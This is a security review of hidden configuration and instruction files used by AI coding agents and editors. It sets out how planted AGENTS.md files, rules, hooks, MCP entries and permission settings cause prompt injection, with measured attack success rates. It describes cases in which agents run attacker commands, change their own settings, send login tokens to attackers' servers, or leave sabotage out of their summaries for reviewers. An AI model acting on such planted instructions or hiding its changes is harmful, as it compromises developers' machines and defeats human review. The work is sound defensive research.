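# Security review of hidden configuration files used by AI coding tools and developer environments

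## Hidden configuration files and why they need a security review

In April and May 2026, attackers emailed software developers links to code repositories that looked like assignments from a recruiter. If a developer cloned one (copied it to their own machine) and opened the folder in an editor such as VS Code or Cursor, a program ran without their asking, because a file in a hidden directory defined a task that runs when the folder opens. Naumaan and Rubio, of the security company Proofpoint, counted over 250 such emails to people in almost 100 organisations and think a North Korea-aligned group very likely sent them.

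The attackers used a normal editor feature, not a flaw. VS Code reads a project's tasks.json file for jobs to run, usually compiling the code or starting a test server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto*, VS Code prompts developers to confirm that they trust the folder, while Cursor ran the task without a prompt. Tools also automatically read and act on many other files that hardly anybody opens.

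### Basic terms

Dotfiles and hidden directories have names that begin with a dot, and ordinary file listings on macOS and Linux leave them out to reduce clutter. Editors, coding agents and build systems keep project settings in hidden directories such as .vscode, .cursor, .claude, .codex, .devcontainer and .github. For a security review, a configuration file is any file, including plain text, that a tool reads to determine its behavior. Some of these files, such as AGENTS.md and package.json, are visible in a project's top folder, and a search only for names that begin with a dot would miss them.

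A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands for a developer. The model itself only produces text. The software and configuration around it, which developers call the harness, determine what the model sees, which tools it has and which actions need a person's approval. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the configuration alone, which includes instructions, skills, hooks, declarations of tool servers and definitions of subagents (helper agents to which the main agent gives part of a job).

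An instruction file is a text file that the agent loads as guidance, usually at the start of a session. Several tools use the name AGENTS.md, while Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md and Cursor has its own rule files. These files typically contain routine information, such as how to run the tests and which naming style the team prefers.

A skill is a folder with instructions for one kind of task, which the agent loads when that task comes up. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes the format. The only required file is SKILL.md, which has a short header with the skill's name and description, followed by free text. The agent uses the description to decide whether the skill suits the current task. The folder may also hold scripts, data files and further instructions.

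A hook is a command that a tool runs automatically when a set event occurs, such as the start of a session. The harness runs the command, so the model has no chance to refuse it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. An MCP server is a program, such as a database connector or a documentation search, that offers tools through MCP. *SkillGate* (2026) explains that the agent contains a client, each tool provider runs as a server, and many agents can use the same server. Despite its name, an MCP server often runs on the developer's own machine, where the agent starts it from a configuration entry.

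Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the way a model takes its input. The developer's request, the project's files and any text from the web arrive as a single stream of tokens (the small units of text a model processes), with no structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. A chatbot that follows injected instructions produces bad text, which the user can ignore, but a coding agent can act on those instructions by running commands.

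### What an entry can do

A configuration entry can have three effects: it can instruct a model, run a command, or change permissions and connections.

An entry that instructs a model works only if the model follows it, which does not happen every time. Liu and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed by planting a poisoned rule file in five codebases, giving Cursor and GitHub Copilot an ordinary programming task, and recording the commands that ran. Across 314 attack texts, the success rate ranged from 41% to 84%. The tests used 2025 versions of both tools, so the exact range probably does not apply to current ones.

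Commands are more certain to take effect than instructions written for a model. A hook, an editor task that runs when a folder is opened, or an entry that starts an MCP server runs a program whether or not a model has read anything. The security company Adversa AI demonstrated this with project files for four command-line agents. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes how one small file defined a helper program under an ordinary name such as "linter" and another approved it in advance. Once the developer had accepted the folder, the helper started before the model had done any reasoning.

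That advance approval is an example of the third effect. Entries that change permissions and connections may pre-approve a class of commands, turn off a prompt the tool would otherwise show, or send the agent's traffic to a different server. Nothing visible happens when the tool reads such an entry. Later, a command may run without the tool asking first, or the tool may send a login token to a stranger's server.

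One file can do all of this because the formats are general. SKILL.md is the clearest example. Its free text instructs the model and can direct the agent to run a bundled script, and an optional header field, allowed-tools, lists tools for the skill to use. In Claude Code, this field only adds approvals, as Kapner and colleagues point out from the product's documentation, even though its name suggests a restriction. The user's own deny rules still apply.

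One effect can also lead to another, which a reviewer who puts each entry in only one category will miss. Liu and colleagues cite a GitHub Copilot vulnerability in which text hidden in source files could lead the agent to edit .vscode/settings.json and turn on automatic approval of terminal commands. An attacker's commands could then run without any action by the user.

### How far a file reaches

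Scope means how far a file applies. A file with project scope applies to one project and is usually stored in its repository, so everyone who clones the repository gets it. A file with user scope applies to one person's whole machine and every project they open there. A file with organisation scope applies to all the machines an organisation manages.

Claude Code has documented settings files for the project, the user and the organisation. The project file is .claude/settings.json in the repository, and the user file is at the same path in the user's home folder. An administrator deploys the organisation's managed settings, which no lower level can override. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* also lists a "project local" file, which holds one person's settings for one project and should not be committed to Git.

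According to Anthropic, when the same setting appears at several levels, managed settings take priority, followed by command-line options, the local file, the project's file, and finally the user's own file. A cloned repository can therefore override a preference that the developer set for their whole machine. Permission rules are an exception, because Claude Code merges them across levels. Anthropic has also stopped projects from controlling at least one dangerous setting. Kapner and colleagues note that, as of version 2.1.257, project files can no longer turn on the mode that skips approval prompts.

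User-level configuration files deserve as much attention as those in the repository, though fewer people check them. According to Anthropic, the .claude.json file in a user's home folder holds their login session, their MCP server settings, and a record of the tools and folders they have approved. An attacker who can alter user-level files does not have to get anything into the organisation's code.

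### Who can write to the files

Project maintainers write most of these entries with good intentions, but sometimes carelessly. Kapner and colleagues scanned 2,660 public repositories that contained an assembled agent set-up and found that 409 of them (15.4%) either named an MCP package without fixing its version or pre-approved a broad class of commands. If the version isn't fixed, the program can change while the entry stays the same. However, the sample favours repositories that advertise their agent tooling, and the researchers counted declarations in files without testing whether any led to harm.

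An outside contributor can include a configuration file in a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews before merging. The file can be dangerous even before the merge, because many projects test each pull request automatically on a continuous integration (CI) server, and Claude Code shows no trust prompt when it runs there without a terminal. According to Help Net Security's account of the Adversa AI research, the contributor's helper program starts as soon as the pipeline runs on that branch and has access to the same deploy keys, signing certificates and cloud tokens as the CI job.

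Someone who has taken over a maintainer's account or computer can add changes without proposing them first. Trend Micro describes attackers who gained remote access to developers' machines, inserted disguised code into their repositories, and rewrote the Git history to hide it. Colleagues who then pulled the changes had good reason to trust the source. The Miasma worm spread launcher files through a commit that carried the name of GitHub's automation account and the title of a routine dependency update.

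Installed packages can also write configuration files, because install scripts and libraries run with the user's permissions. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's red team demonstrated a compromised library that checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file's instructions led the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and omit the change from its summary for reviewers. Removing a malicious package may not remove the files it wrote. A forum post, *i handed claude code the keys*, describes session hooks that stayed on disk after the package was removed. The post is a weak source, but its account is consistent with how package managers work.

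AI coding agents also write configuration files. When a developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approved command to .claude/settings.local.json, including any password typed into the command. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of that file on GitHub, containing 2,539 secrets. No attacker had planted these files. Git should have ignored them, but the ignore rule is stored on the developer's machine and is not copied with the project.

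Websites can also plant these files, because a browser can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) describes an unexplained AGENTS.md that the company found in a customer's Downloads folder. Codex obeys such a file only in a folder it trusts, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of Forever's tests, most of which used a harmless stand-in for it. Codex first changed its own user-level settings so that every later session, in any project, would run the attacker's command. Forever ran the tests itself and sells protection against this kind of attack, so the percentage is less reliable than the account of the mechanism,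 which other teams can check.

### Why code review and dependency scanning miss them

Reviewers can miss harmful configuration changes because they don't read the files closely or don't recognize what the files launch. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* argues that most review workflows skim past changes to directories such as .vscode and .claude as scaffolding. The launcher entries it examined are a few lines long, and the harmful program is in another file. SafeDep sells scanning tools, but teams can follow its advice to review these files like code without buying them.

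Instruction files are harder to review because they may contain no code. The document Forever found was 13 KB of what looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Its length helped the attack, since Codex refused a short request to install the package. A reviewer has to consider what an agent with a terminal would do after reading each sentence, which is a different skill from checking a program for bugs.

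Many of these files never reach a review, because user-level settings, files in Downloads and files that Git ignores do not appear in pull requests. Git hooks, which are scripts in the .git directory that run at moments such as a commit, do not appear there either. Git does not copy them when somebody clones a repository, but a zip archive can include them. In *I Inspected My Take-Home Interview Project. It Was a Whole Operation* (2026), the software engineer Appaji describes receiving a job assignment as such an archive. He found nothing suspicious in the list of Python packages, but when he listed the hidden directories, he found a hook that would have downloaded and run a program at his next commit.

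His package list was clean because the attack was not in a package. Dependency scanners miss this kind of attack too, because they compare the packages a project declares with records of known bad ones, or look for code that runs during installation. A hook in a settings file is neither a declared package nor install-time code. Figures from Ox Security, a vendor that analysed 542,207 components between July and October 2026, suggest a similar problem with skills. *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that 26% of the skills the company flagged contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions. None ran code at installation, so a scanner that looks only for install-time code would have passed all of them.

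### What a reviewer stands to lose

Developers have long assumed that cloning and reading a repository is safe and that the risk comes from running its code. With tools that act on configuration files, the risk now begins when the project is opened. This is a problem for people whose job is to review unfamiliar code, because inspecting a suspicious project with a coding agent may trigger the malicious entry they were looking for.

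The program that starts has the reviewer's permissions, so it can read SSH keys (files used to log in to servers), cloud credentials, command history, and the source code of other projects on the same machine. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* also lists authenticated sessions and connections to build and deployment systems, some of which lead to production. The attackers in the fake-recruiter campaign mostly wanted money. SC Media's *Suspected North Korean actors use fake 'coding assignments' to steal crypto* lists 35 browser wallet extensions, 18 wallet applications, and saved passwords among the targets. On macOS and Linux, a fake password prompt collected the system password, and the malware then restarted itself with full administrative rights.

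An attacker can also take over an account without running code on the victim's machine. Forever's researchers wrote an instruction file for Claude Code that presented a settings change as setup for the company's internal gateway. In about half of their tests, Claude Code made the change and then sent its requests, each with the user's login token, to the researchers' server. They used a captured token to take over the account.

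SafeDep advises treating any machine that has opened and trusted one of the Miasma repositories as exposed. The first credentials to replace are GitHub and npm tokens and any cloud keys the session could reach.

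## Which files each tool creates and reads

In April 2026, Anthropic still told users that Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and not AGENTS.md. Version 2.1.277 changed that. *Claude Code Memory*, a page of personal notes by dsebastien, dates the release to 18 September. After the update, Claude Code could start following an AGENTS.md file it had previously ignored, even if no one had edited the file.

Lists like these go out of date within months, so each row in the Claude Code and Codex tables below gives the month of its source documentation. In the "Effects" column, "instruct", "run" and "permit" refer to the three effects described earlier, and "permit" covers both permissions and connections.

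### Claude Code

The rows dated May come from Anthropic's *Explore the .claude directory*, and the others come from newer pages of the same documentation. A path that begins with `~/` is in the user's home folder.

| Path | Scope | Who creates it | Committed? | When Claude Code reads it | Effects | Dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `CLAUDE.md` or `.claude/CLAUDE.md` | Project | People, or Claude Code through `/init` | Yes | Session start; copies in subfolders when the agent opens a file there | Instruct | Nov 2026 |
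| `AGENTS.md` | Project | People | Yes | Same, but by default only if there is no CLAUDE.md | Instruct | Nov 2026 |
| `CLAUDE.local.md` | One user in one project | The user | No | Together with CLAUDE.md | Instruct | Nov 2026 |
| `.claude/rules/*.md` | Project; user copy in `~/.claude/rules/` | People | Yes | Session start, or when the agent opens a matching file | Instruct | Nov 2026 |
| `.claude/settings.json` | Project | People | Yes | Session start and after edits | Run, permit | Oct 2026 |
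| `.claude/settings.local.json` | One user in one project | Claude Code or the user | No | Session start and after edits | Run, permit | Oct 2026 |
| `~/.claude/settings.json` | User | Claude Code or the user | No | Session start and after edits | Run, permit | Oct 2026 |
| Managed settings | Organisation | Administrators | No | Session start, then on a schedule or after edits | Instruct, run, permit | Nov 2026 |
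| `~/.claude.json` | User | Claude Code | No | Session start | Run, permit | May 2026 |
| `.mcp.json` | Project | People | Yes | Session start | Run, permit | May 2026 |
| `.claude/skills/`, `.claude/commands/` | Project; user copies in `~/.claude/` | People | Yes | When the user or the model calls one | Instruct, run, permit | May 2026 |
| `.claude/agents/*.md` | Project; user copy in `~/.claude/agents/` | People | Yes | When the main agent hands over a task | Instruct, permit | May 2026 |
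| `.claude/agent-memory/` | Project | Subagents | Yes | When the subagent runs | Instruct | May 2026 |
| `~/.claude/projects/<project>/memory/` | One user in one project | The agent | No | Session start | Instruct | Nov 2026 |

Installing Claude Code doesn't create any settings files, according to Anthropic. Changing the theme in the `/config` menu creates the user file, and giving a command standing approval for the first time creates the local one. Teams normally write the shared project file themselves, but a developer using the VS Code extension can choose to save an approval there. The approval then applies to the whole team once the edit is committed.

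The fourth settings file holds managed policy, which administrators can also deliver through device management or the claude.ai console. A fifth file, `~/.claude.json`, is beside the `.claude` folder in the home directory, so a search inside that folder misses it. Claude Code writes this file for its own use and keeps the five most recent backups in `~/.claude/backups/`. The file holds account details, so the backups should have the same protection as the original.

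When several files set the same key, the order of precedence given earlier determines which value applies. For example, if a team's shared file selects a Sonnet model and one developer prefers Opus, she can set Opus in her local file, which changes the model only for her sessions.

Lists, such as the permission rules, merge instead. If the user file allows `git log`, the shared file allows `npm test` and the local file allows Docker commands, the agent may run all of them without asking. Each file can add entries but can't remove another file's. A reviewer who reads only the shared file therefore sees only part of what the agent may do, and deleting a rule from that file doesn't revoke a permission that a developer's own file also grants.

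A few settings follow neither pattern. Claude Code takes the whole `fallbackModel` list, which names backup models, from the highest-priority file that defines it. For `maxEffortLevel`, which caps how hard a model reasons, it applies the lowest cap that any file sets. Some security settings keep their stricter value even when a higher level is more permissive. Environment variables are outside the order, and a model name in `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` overrides the `model` key in every file. `/status` lists the settings files that Claude Code loaded but not which file supplied each value, so a reviewer has to open all of them to work out the effective configuration.

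Claude Code also watches these files while it runs. It applies most edits to the current session, including changes to permissions and hooks, and it picks up a new settings file in the project's `.claude` folder even if that folder didn't exist when the session began. So a developer who pulls a colleague's commit in one window can change what an agent in another window is allowed to do, as can an install script that writes to the file. An organisation can log these changes with a ConfigChange hook, which runs at each edit Claude Code detects but not for policy that arrives through device management or the console.

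A syntax error in a settings file can weaken a policy without warning. Settings files are strict JSON, so a trailing comma or a comment makes one invalid. An interactive session opens with an error dialog, but a non-interactive run, such as one on a CI server, skips the broken user, project or local file and continues. If that file held the team's deny rules, the run doesn't apply them. Running `claude doctor` afterwards lists what the tool dropped.

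Git may not ignore `settings.local.json` if a developer creates it by hand. When Claude Code first writes this file in a Git repository that doesn't already ignore it, it adds the pattern `**/.claude/settings.local.json` to the user's global excludes file, which lists files for Git to leave out of commits in every repository on that machine. The excludes file is usually `~/.config/git/ignore`, unless the user's Git settings name another. Creating `settings.local.json` by hand doesn't add the pattern; Claude Code adds it only when it writes to the file. A line in the project's own `.gitignore` is a better safeguard because everyone who clones the repository gets it.

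Since version 2.1.211, when a session starts in a subfolder, Claude Code normally reads and writes the local file at the repository root, so one approval covers the whole repository. Older versions kept the file in the starting folder, and Claude Code still reads those older files and merges their permission rules. On Windows, and in a few other cases, the file stays in the starting folder. The shared `settings.json` always comes from the session's working directory, so a copy committed at the root has no effect when a developer starts the tool in a subfolder.

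Claude Code joins every CLAUDE.md instruction file from the top of the file system down to the working directory, with the closest one last. According to Anthropic, the search continues above the repository root, so a CLAUDE.md in the parent folder of a developer's projects applies to all of them, even though a scan of the repositories would not find it.

Claude also writes notes for itself, a feature that Anthropic calls auto memory and turns on by default in local sessions. Each new session loads the index of these notes, MEMORY.md, up to the first 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever comes first. Claude Code normally deletes session transcripts after 30 days, but it keeps the notes until a person or the agent removes them. A false claim added to the notes during a compromised session could therefore still influence the agent months later.

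### Codex

Codex keeps its settings in TOML, a plain-text format of keys and values. Most rows in this table follow OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* and *Config basics*, as they stood in late May and early June 2026. The skills row comes from a third party, Vaughan (2026), who describes a typical team repository.

| Path | Scope | Who creates it | Committed? | When Codex reads it | Effects | Dated |
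|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md`, `AGENTS.override.md` | Project | People | Yes | Once, at the start of a run | Instruct | June 2026 |
| The same names in `~/.codex/` | User | The user | No | Once, at the start of a run | Instruct | June 2026 |
| `.codex/config.toml` | Project | People | Yes | At the start, if the user trusts the project | Instruct, run, permit | June 2026 |
| `.codex/hooks.json` | Project | People | Yes | At the start, if the user trusts the project | Run | June 2026 |
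| `.codex/rules/` | Project | People | Yes | At the start, if the user trusts the project | Permit | June 2026 |
| `~/.codex/config.toml`, `~/.codex/hooks.json` | User | The user | No | At the start | Instruct, run, permit | June 2026 |
| `~/.codex/<profile>.config.toml` | User | The user | No | When the user selects that profile | Instruct, run, permit | June 2026 |
| `/etc/codex/config.toml` | Whole machine | Administrators | No | At the start | Instruct, run, permit | May 2026 |
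| `.agents/skills/` | Project | People | Yes | When a task calls for the skill | Instruct, run | May 2026 (third party) |

When a developer starts Codex in `services/payments`, a folder inside a larger repository, Codex searches upward for the project root, which by default is the nearest folder that contains `.git`. It then loads every `.codex/config.toml` from the root down to `services/payments`. If two files set the same key, the one closest to the working directory takes precedence, so a file in the payments folder can override the root file that the team reviewed. A colleague who starts Codex at the root won't get that override, because Codex doesn't load configuration from folders below the one it starts in.

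Command-line options override the project files, which override the user's own file, the machine-wide file and the built-in defaults. The position of profiles, which are named sets of preferences that a user selects when starting Codex, is less clear. *Config basics* placed them above project files in late May, while *Advanced Configuration* placed them below in early June. The June version is probably the better guide because it describes the newer format, in which each profile has its own file. A team that depends on the order should test it on the version it runs.

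Codex hooks can be in `hooks.json` or inside `config.toml`. OpenAI states that if hooks are in both at the same level, Codex loads both and prints a warning. A scan that looks only for `hooks.json` would miss hooks in `config.toml`.

Codex searches for AGENTS.md files in a similar way but uses a different kind of precedence. It first reads the user's global file, then takes at most one file from each folder from the project root to the working directory. An AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md in the same folder. In OpenAI's example, the payments folder holds both, and Codex ignores the AGENTS.md. Codex joins the chosen files in order, with the one closest to the working directory last.

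OpenAI describes later text in AGENTS.md as overriding earlier text, but the harness doesn't enforce this. It gives the model both instructions, and the model normally gives more weight to the later one, whereas with `config.toml` the program picks one value and discards the other. Anthropic warns that in the equivalent case in Claude Code, the model may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. A safe rule in a nested file therefore may not cancel a dangerous one at the root.

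Codex has a default size limit of 32 KiB for project guidance. OpenAI's AGENTS.md guide applies the limit to the combined size of the files, whereas *Advanced Configuration* applies it to each file. If the limit is combined, a long file at the root can leave little or no room for nested ones, because Codex adds files from the top down. Either way, the limit does little for security, since the 13 KB document that Forever Security found in a Downloads folder is well under it.

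Claude Code has much higher limits. At launch, it loads each CLAUDE.md in full if the file is no larger than 4 MiB. For files that load later from subfolders, the current limit is 40,000 characters in a session with a 200,000-token context window. If one of these files is longer, the agent gets the beginning and a note to read the rest.

Codex builds its instructions once per run, so edits to AGENTS.md during a session take effect only in the next one. OpenAI notes that in the usual sandbox mode, some environments keep `.git` and `.codex` read-only even where the agent can write to the rest of the project. This partly protects the project's settings from the agent. AGENTS.md is in neither folder, which is consistent with the attack NVIDIA demonstrated, in which a compromised library created that file.

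### Editors and other agents

The table for the remaining tools is less certain. Rows marked "import list" take their paths from Anthropic's list, as of November 2026, of other products' instruction files that Claude Code's `/init` command reads when it drafts a CLAUDE.md. "Attack reports" marks files that appeared in the incidents and vulnerabilities described earlier. "Unconfirmed" marks file names that are common among developers but not backed by a current vendor page. The other details in all these rows need checking against the version in use.

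| Tool and path | Scope | Who creates it | Committed? | When the tool reads it | Effects | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor: `.cursor/rules/`, `.cursorrules` | Project | People | Yes | When its agent works in the project | Instruct | Import list |
| Cursor: `.cursor/mcp.json` | Project or user | People | Sometimes | When the project opens | Run, permit | Unconfirmed |
| GitHub Copilot: `.github/copilot-instructions.md` | Project | People | Yes | When Copilot works in the project | Instruct | Import list |
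| VS Code: `.vscode/tasks.json` | Project | People | Often | When the folder opens, or when someone starts a task | Run | Attack reports |
| VS Code: `.vscode/settings.json` | Project | People or the editor | Often | When the folder opens and after edits | Permit | Attack reports |
| Windsurf: `.windsurf/rules/`, `.windsurfrules` | Project | People | Yes | When its agent works in the project | Instruct | Import list |
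| Gemini CLI: `GEMINI.md` | Project or user | People | Yes, in projects | Session start | Instruct | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini CLI: `.gemini/settings.json` | Project or user | People or the tool | Sometimes | Session start | Run, permit | Unconfirmed |
| Aider: `.aider.conf.yml` | Project or user | People | Sometimes | At launch | Instruct, run, permit | Unconfirmed |
| JetBrains editors: `.idea/` | Project | The editor | In part | When the project opens | Run, permit | Unconfirmed |
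| Zed: `.zed/settings.json`, `.zed/tasks.json` | Project | People | Sometimes | When the project opens; tasks when someone starts them | Run, permit | Unconfirmed |

Finding no file at these paths doesn't prove that a tool has no configuration on the machine, especially where the tool's row is unconfirmed. A full list would also include dev container definitions and CI workflow files, which follow their own rules.

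### Why a list of paths stays incomplete

Setting the `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` environment variable moves everything that Claude Code would otherwise keep in `~/.claude`, and Anthropic notes that `.claude.json` moves too. A scan of the default location will then find either nothing or old files that are no longer in use.

`CODEX_HOME` does the same for Codex. One of OpenAI's examples points it at the project's `.codex` folder to give an automation user a separate profile. Codex then treats the repository's files as the user's personal ones, which it loads whether or not the user has trusted the project. Login credentials may also end up in the repository folder, since Codex keeps `auth.json` in that directory when it stores credentials in a file.

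Codex can also treat files with arbitrary names as instructions. The setting `project_doc_fallback_filenames` lists names to try in a folder that has no AGENTS.md, and OpenAI's example uses TEAM_GUIDE.md. The example is in a user's own settings, but a trusted repository can apparently set the key too, because it isn't on OpenAI's list of keys that Codex ignores in project settings. In Claude Code, a line such as `@docs/guide.md` in a CLAUDE.md imports that file, which can import others, up to four steps deep. Claude Code asks for approval when a project's import points outside the working directory, but not when the target is inside it.

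Symbolic links, which are file names that point to other files, cause a similar problem. Claude Code follows them in `.claude/rules/`, so the text the agent receives may come from a file stored elsewhere.

Instruction files in subfolders are harder to find because they may not load at the start. Claude Code reads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md only when the agent opens, writes or edits another file there, so listing the loaded files at launch won't reveal it. In a large repository, an instruction file beside a rarely used module might go unread for months and then take effect when someone first asks the agent to fix that module.

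Plugins are packages of extensions for an agent. A repository's `.claude/settings.json` can name a plugin and the marketplace that supplies it, but the installed files are in `~/.claude/plugins` on each developer's machine, so a reviewer of the repository cannot see what the plugin contains. Claude Code also keeps the old version of a plugin for seven days after an update or removal, so a scan of that folder can find files that are no longer active.

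Shared formats make it hard to tell which tool a file belongs to. Claude Code and Codex both read AGENTS.md, but Codex prefers AGENTS.override.md, which Claude Code ignores. If a folder contains both files, the two tools receive different instructions, and a reviewer who opens only AGENTS.md misses the ones Codex uses. By default, Claude Code doesn't read AGENTS.md if there is a CLAUDE.md in the working directory or any folder above it, or if the developer has a private CLAUDE.local.md there. Claude Code can therefore miss a team's safety guidance in AGENTS.md on one machine without any visible change to the repository.

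Content can also move between formats. The `/init` command selects relevant content from Cursor and Copilot rules and writes it into a new CLAUDE.md. The `/import` command appends a one-time copy of a supported agent's instruction files and brings over its MCP servers and skills. An old Cursor rule that nobody reviews because the team has stopped using Cursor could enter Claude Code this way, and deleting the original would not remove the copy.

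### README, package.json and Gemfile

Some visible files that developers consider an ordinary part of a project can also influence an agent's behavior or start a program. Whether they count as configuration depends on how a tool uses them.

A README is normally documentation for people, but it becomes an instruction file when a CLAUDE.md imports it, even though the README itself doesn't change. Anthropic's documentation uses a README as an example of a file to import. An agent may also open a README on its own to learn about a project, in which case the text is ordinary content that could contain a prompt injection. The import is a useful test for whether to list a README as an instruction file in an inventory, since a scanner can detect it and a reviewer can record it.

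The `scripts` section of a JavaScript project's package.json gives short names to commands. Typing `npm test` runs the command stored under "test", so an agent's instructions and permissions don't need to mention that command. OpenAI's sample AGENTS.md includes an instruction to run `npm test` after each change to a JavaScript file, and Anthropic's sample settings file lets the agent run `npm test` and `npm run` without asking. Each is sensible on its own, but in a project that uses both, anyone who can edit the `scripts` section can choose what the agent runs, and the diff shows no change to any agent file.

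A Gemfile is a Ruby program that lists the packages a Ruby project needs. Ruby's package manager, Bundler, executes the file to get the list, so any other code in it runs as well. This can happen during an installation or when a developer runs an ordinary project command through Bundler, so an agent with approval for such a command can trigger it without reading the Gemfile first.

A review limited to hidden directories misses the README, `package.json`, the Gemfile and `.mcp.json`, which has a hidden name but isn't inside a hidden directory. Reviewers can find the relevant files by following references. If an instruction file imports the README, the README joins the inventory. If a permission rule covers `npm run`, the `scripts` section of `package.json` joins it, while the dependency list stays with the dependency scanner. This is more practical than treating every build file as agent configuration,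 because developers change `package.json` so often that reviewers would soon stop reading the alerts. The Gemfile needs the same review as any other source code, including the lines that don't name a package.

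## Files that give instructions to the model

An instruction file has no effect until the harness copies its text into the model's context, which is all the input the model receives for its next step. The tools load the main files automatically when a session starts.

### How the text reaches the model

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents commonly build a prompt. The agent starts with the vendor's instructions (the system prompt), adds the skills and rules, adds the user's request, and sends it all to the model. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats. A rule early in the prompt can therefore influence every later step, including steps unrelated to the rule's purpose.

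*A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor also puts rules at the start of the context. Cursor accepts project rules in `.cursor/rules`, whose headers can limit them to certain paths, as well as a user's own rules, team rules on enterprise plans, and AGENTS.md. Cursor declared the older `.cursorrules` file a legacy format in February 2025 but still supported it at the time of the study, so a forgotten file may still reach the model.

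OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, puts AGENTS.md in the system context, which models learn to treat as the most authoritative part of the prompt. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* that OpenCode does this without checking the file's contents. Other harnesses may place the file differently and so give it more or less weight.

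The weight a model gives to an instruction is only a tendency. If a rule file forbids downloads and the user asks for one, the model has to choose which instruction to follow, unless a separate permission rule blocks the command.

### Why the model cannot tell who wrote a line

Model makers put markers in the prompt to separate system text, user text and tool results. These markers show how text arrived, but not who wrote it. If an attacker gets one line merged into a team's AGENTS.md, the coding tool loads it with the rest of the file, and the model has no record of which commit or person it came from.

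The markers are also less reliable than they look. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models judge the source of text by its style and position. Day and colleagues tested this by placing an instruction in README files, either as plain text or surrounded by an imitation of the markers around a system message. The software that prepared the prompt treated the imitation as ordinary text, so the model never received a genuine marker. When the instruction was at the end of the file, the model still obeyed the imitation version in 20% of the sessions in which it opened the file, compared with 2% for the plain version. In its reasoning, the model referred to the text as system instructions. At the top of the file, the imitation gave no advantage (6% against 8%).

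A file's name can also carry instructions. Liu and colleagues cite a vulnerability in the Windsurf editor, which added file names to the model's prompt. An attacker could put instructions in a file name and extract data from the machine without any action by the user.

### A suggestion or a command

Suppose a project's `.cursor/rules` folder contains a rule that instructs the agent to run a setup script before it starts work. Cursor loads the rule whenever its conditions match, but loading it doesn't run anything. The model may generate a command to run the script, ignore the rule or output a warning about it. If it generates the command, Cursor's settings determine whether the developer sees an approval prompt or the script starts immediately.

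A script named in a rule runs only if the model follows the rule, whereas a hook would run the same script regardless. For any entry, a reviewer can ask whether the program would still start if the model refused.

A rule that only suggests running a script can work almost like a command if the developer has turned on automatic approval, because whether the script runs then depends only on the model's judgement. Liu and colleagues describe a vulnerability in Cursor 1.7 and earlier in which automatically loaded rule files, combined with permissive settings, could let an attacker run commands remotely. In an inventory, the rule belongs with the instructions and the script with the code. The script needs its own review because someone can change it without touching the rule.

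### How often agents obey: AIShellJack

The success rates of 41% to 84% given earlier come from AIShellJack, a test framework that Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Your AI, My Shell*. They took 314 attack tasks from Atomic Red Team, an open-source set of small tests that security teams use to check their monitoring. The tasks cover 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, and range from listing a machine's settings to creating user accounts.

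The researchers removed openly hostile words from the task descriptions and presented each task as a compulsory first step for debugging. They added the descriptions to five Cursor rule files from a popular public collection and paired each file with a real codebase of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. A script opened each project, asked the agent to refactor the code according to the rules, and logged the agent's commands for up to three minutes. Both editors had permission to run commands without asking.

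In Cursor's Auto mode, where Cursor chooses the model, 66.9% to 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the codebase. The researchers compared editors and models on one TypeScript project.

| Editor and model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cursor 1.2.2, Auto mode | 83.4% |
| Cursor 1.2.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% in the text, 73.9% in a table |
| Cursor 1.2.2, Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
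| GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The same model followed the files' instructions more often in Cursor than in Copilot, so the tool seems to matter as well as the model. In the most resistant combination, Copilot with Gemini, the agent ran only ordinary development commands in 44.9% of tests.

An attack counted as a success if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's purpose, even if the command didn't finish. That could inflate the rates, but two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. Their judgement matched the automatic classification in 99.1% of cases. Each test ran only once, so small differences between rows are uncertain.

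The wording of the rule affected the attack's success far more than the wording of the developer's request. In a smaller test with 20 tasks, the standard attack text succeeded 15 times. It never succeeded without the heading that made the task compulsory, but it succeeded 17 times when only the debugging excuse was removed. Changing the developer's request, even to an unrelated job such as rewriting the README, still gave between 15 and 19 successes.

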